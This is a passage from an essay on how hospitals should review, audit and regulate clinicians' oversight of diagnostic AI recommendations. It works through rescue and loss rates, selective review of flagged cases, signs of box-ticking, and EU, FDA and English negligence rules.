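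That is the main argument against human review of a more accurate AI, and there is evidence for it. The physicians who checked CORA's answers and the doctors in the melanoma study were less accurate than the AI alone. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a Microsoft system that solved up to 85% of a set of diagnostic case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. It also quotes legal scholars who expect malpractice law to require using such machines once they are demonstrably better.

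The argument assumes that the loss rate stays about the same, but a hospital may be able to lower it. If clinicians overruled a strong AI only when they could name a discriminating finding it lacked, such as this man's swollen calf, they would probably abandon few right answers. They would also correct fewer wrong ones, since some of the AI's errors come from misreading information it did have. Nobody has tested such a rule, but it seems more promising than asking clinicians to be sceptical in general.

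Most hospitals don't accept every recommendation now, so their current practice is a second baseline. Suppose that unstructured review of the same 1,000 recommendations corrects 20 errors and changes 27 right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of 7. Written comparison corrects 30 and introduces 36, a net loss of 6. The hospital could truthfully report that written comparison improved on its previous practice, although its clinicians would still make fewer errors by accepting every recommendation.

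### Weighing errors and choosing cases

The condition can also take account of how much harm each error does. If correcting a wrong recommendation prevents harm *H*ᵣ on average, and abandoning a right one causes harm *H*ₗ, review is worthwhile when

(1 − *a*) × *r* × *H*ᵣ > *a* × *l* × *H*ₗ.

With 30 corrections and 45 losses, review breaks even if the average correction prevents one and a half times as much harm as the average loss causes. That could easily be true where the software recommends dangerous treatments, but it could also be false, because an abandoned recommendation might have saved the patient. A hospital should decide how to weigh corrections against losses before it sees its results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose weights that favour its existing policy.

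At three minutes each, 1,000 comparisons also take 50 hours of clinicians' time. With the lower loss rate, they produce 12 more correct decisions, or roughly one for every four hours.

Reviewing fewer cases can help with both problems if the AI's errors cluster. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* suggests running a second program alongside the AI to flag patients who differ from those in its training data. Its example is fracture software trained on mixed ages, which wrongly flagged many children's wrists because their growth plates look different. Suppose such a program flags 200 of the 1,000 patients, and 60 of the AI's 100 errors are among them. The rescue rate is still 30% and the loss rate 5%.

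| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 |
| Right recommendations abandoned | 7 of 140 | 38 of 760 |
| Net effect of review | +11 | −26 |

Reviewing everyone reduces the number of right decisions by 15, while reviewing only the flagged patients increases it by 11 and takes a fifth of the time, but leaves 40 errors unexamined. The increase depends on the flag working and on clinicians being as good at correcting errors in unusual patients as in others, though unusual patients may be hard for them too. A hospital could also review any recommendation that would be dangerous or irreversible if wrong, whether or not the patient is unusual.

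It should also review a small random sample of the rest. Otherwise it will not notice if the AI becomes less accurate, for example after a change in how the laboratory reports a test, and every calculation above depends on knowing *a*.

A check that starts from a recommendation can't cover cases in which the software makes none. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, suggests that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance, and calls this "AI Omission Trust". In its hypothetical example, a radiology department uses software that detects 95% of lung nodules. The radiologist must document an independent reading when the software flags a nodule, but nothing triggers that check when the software misses one. The hospital then records the missed nodule as the radiologist's oversight, without mentioning the software. The idea is untested,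 but the share of cases without an alert can be large. Hospitals set version 2 of the Epic sepsis model to catch 60% of cases, so an audit of its alerts would leave out the other 40%.

Karraz and Shahin think forcing clinicians to judge first can't help here, because there is no decision point at which to do it. That is too pessimistic for X-rays, since a radiologist reads each one anyway and could record a reading before seeing whether the software has flagged anything. Their objection is fair for sepsis alerts, where nobody may be looking at the patient until the alert appears.

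### What an auditor should measure

No validated audit exists for this practice. The measures below follow from the steps described so far.

| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals recorded before the AI was read | Compare the time of the note with the time the clinician first opened the AI's answer | She may have heard the answer from a colleague |
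| Number and plausibility of rivals | Ask a second clinician, who does not know the outcome, whether each rival accounts for the findings and would change the treatment | A long list of weak rivals |
| Whether she sought a discriminating test | Look for an examination or result that the explanations predict differently, and check that someone obtained it | Tests that every such patient gets |
| Rescue and loss rates | Compare the AI's recommendation, her provisional plan and her final decision with what later proved right | Cases in which nobody ever established the diagnosis |
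| Time taken | Time from opening the case to the decision, and from the decision to treatment | Interruptions |
| Performance on seeded errors | Simulated cases with recommendations known to be right or wrong | Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones |

The rescue and loss rates matter most, but they are the hardest to obtain because someone has to decide what the right answer was. Experts should do this from the whole record, including later results, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the clinician's choice. Even then, the clinician's choice affects what evidence the record contains. If the clinician accepts the sepsis alert and never orders a scan, a clot may go unrecorded, and the experts may count the alert as right. Following up a random sample of accepted recommendations as closely as the rejected ones would reduce this bias.

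An auditor can use the clinician's provisional plan to see where each success came from. If she ranked embolism first before opening the AI's answer, the review protected a right answer from bad advice. If she ranked sepsis first and changed her mind while filling in the table, the comparison led her to an answer that neither she nor the AI had started with. This never happened in the 44 decisions in the CORA study where both began wrong. A hospital that finds the same pattern should probably work on where its clinicians get rival explanations before asking them to compare more carefully.

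The audit also needs many cases. After 1,000 reviewed recommendations with a 30% rescue rate and a 5% loss rate, the best estimate is a net 15 fewer right decisions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31 fewer to one more. A single ward could use the practice for years without learning whether it helps. Hospitals could pool their results, or introduce the practice on different wards at randomly chosen times and compare wards that have started with those that haven't. Such a staggered introduction would also be the closest thing yet to the missing trial.

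An auditor can get answers faster by planting errors, because the right answer to each case is already known. Planted errors belong in simulated cases, since a false recommendation about a real patient could reach the patient before anyone intercepts it. The set also has to include right recommendations that look odd, or a clinician could get a perfect score by rejecting everything that looks odd. If half of the recommendations are wrong, clinicians will soon become more suspicious than they would be on the ward, but lowering the share to one in ten means the auditor needs many more cases.

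### Signs of form-filling

Clinicians who have to complete a form for every alert may learn to fill it in without comparing the explanations. One sign is a note that would fit another patient. An auditor can remove the names from ten notes about breathless patients and ask a colleague to match them to the charts. If the colleague can't, the notes probably contain little that is specific to each patient.

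The listed rivals can show whether the clinician seriously considered alternatives to the AI's answer. A panic attack listed for a patient with a blood pressure of 94/60 would not have changed the plan, and neither would a rival dismissed as "clinically unlikely" without a supporting finding. Some notes give only evidence that fits the AI's answer, or name a test that could distinguish the explanations but that nobody ordered. Timestamps may show that the clinician wrote and rejected two rivals within twenty seconds, or that she entered her "independent" view a minute after opening the AI's.

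Other signs appear only across many cases. If clinicians accept 99% of recommendations both on the ward where the AI does well and on the ward where it does badly, they are probably not responding to its errors. If the AI's answer comes first in every table of probabilities, someone may be choosing the probabilities to fit that answer.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. On a ward full of patients recovering from hip surgery, embolism should appear in many notes, and an experienced doctor may need only twenty seconds to compare the explanations. The signs are therefore better for choosing which notes to read closely than for scoring individual doctors. If a hospital sets a target of two rivals per note, doctors will list two even when one is weak, and the experiments with weak alternatives suggest that adding them can make the leading answer look stronger.

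A program that drafts clinical notes could also fill in the form. It could easily generate two plausible rival explanations, the evidence for each and a reason for rejecting them. The result might be better written than a tired doctor's, and it would pass most of the checks above. Auditors therefore need to know who or what wrote the comparison, as well as when.

### What European law expects of the reviewer

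The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-enabled medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, companies must supply such systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

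The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the company and the authorities. Neither article requires a doctor to name a rival explanation. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis.

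Comparing explanations would help with part of this. A doctor who has written down embolism and looked for a swollen calf has grounds for overriding the alert. She has also done more about automation bias than stay aware of it, which was not enough to protect the students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues. But the comparison doesn't show her how the software performs in surgical patients or give her the authority or time to act on what she finds. The company and the hospital remain responsible for those. The hospital may organize its own oversight resources, so it could adopt the practice as one of its measures.

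How anyone would check compliance is unclear. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that organizations tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. Rescue and loss rates would be much better evidence, but the Act does not explicitly require them.

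These rules will not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, the starting date that the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives for AI in regulated products, following amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that the simplest devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, will be exempt because they fall outside the high-risk category. It also reports that the Commission will be able to waive requirements that medical device law already imposes.

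A separate reform could go further. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that the Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, so that only a short list of the AI Act's requirements would still apply to it. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the reform of device law in December. A hospital that designs its review around Article 14 may therefore find that the article no longer applies directly to its software.

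### What US guidance and English negligence law expect

The FDA's January 2026 guidance is non-binding and addresses software makers. Its condition on independent review applies to the product, so a doctor can't satisfy it by reviewing the advice carefully. The sepsis software in this man's case would not meet this condition. The FDA treats alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as regulated medical devices, partly because a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. That lack of time would also make it hard to compare explanations.

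For software used for less urgent decisions, the guidance describes much of what a clinician would need for a comparison. It recommends that the product list its inputs, include a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated it, and flag missing or unexpected data for the patient. In one example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because the doctor can't see which information from the record it used, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables drove the recommendation.

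The guidance is less strict about alternatives. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, provided the alternatives are "highly improbable" and the software meets the other conditions. But if the developer left out the true diagnosis, the software could rate the remaining alternatives as highly improbable and show the doctor a single, wrong diagnosis.

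Negligence law, at least in England, is closer to what a comparison can provide. Berz explains that a doctor is liable for making an unreasonable choice, not simply a wrong one. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor has a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. A court may infer negligence if a doctor departs from an established protocol without an explanation. If the hospital's sepsis protocol calls for the bolus, the doctor's note about the swollen calf is her explanation for withholding it.

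Berz also argues that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve information under its control, so the hospital has reason to keep the AI's output with the note. Neither record protects the doctor from a claim. In a 1999 case, *Marriott*, the court was prepared to find it indefensible not to refer a patient for further investigation, even though the chance of serious harm was small. A note that named embolism as a possibility could count against a doctor who then did nothing to rule it out.
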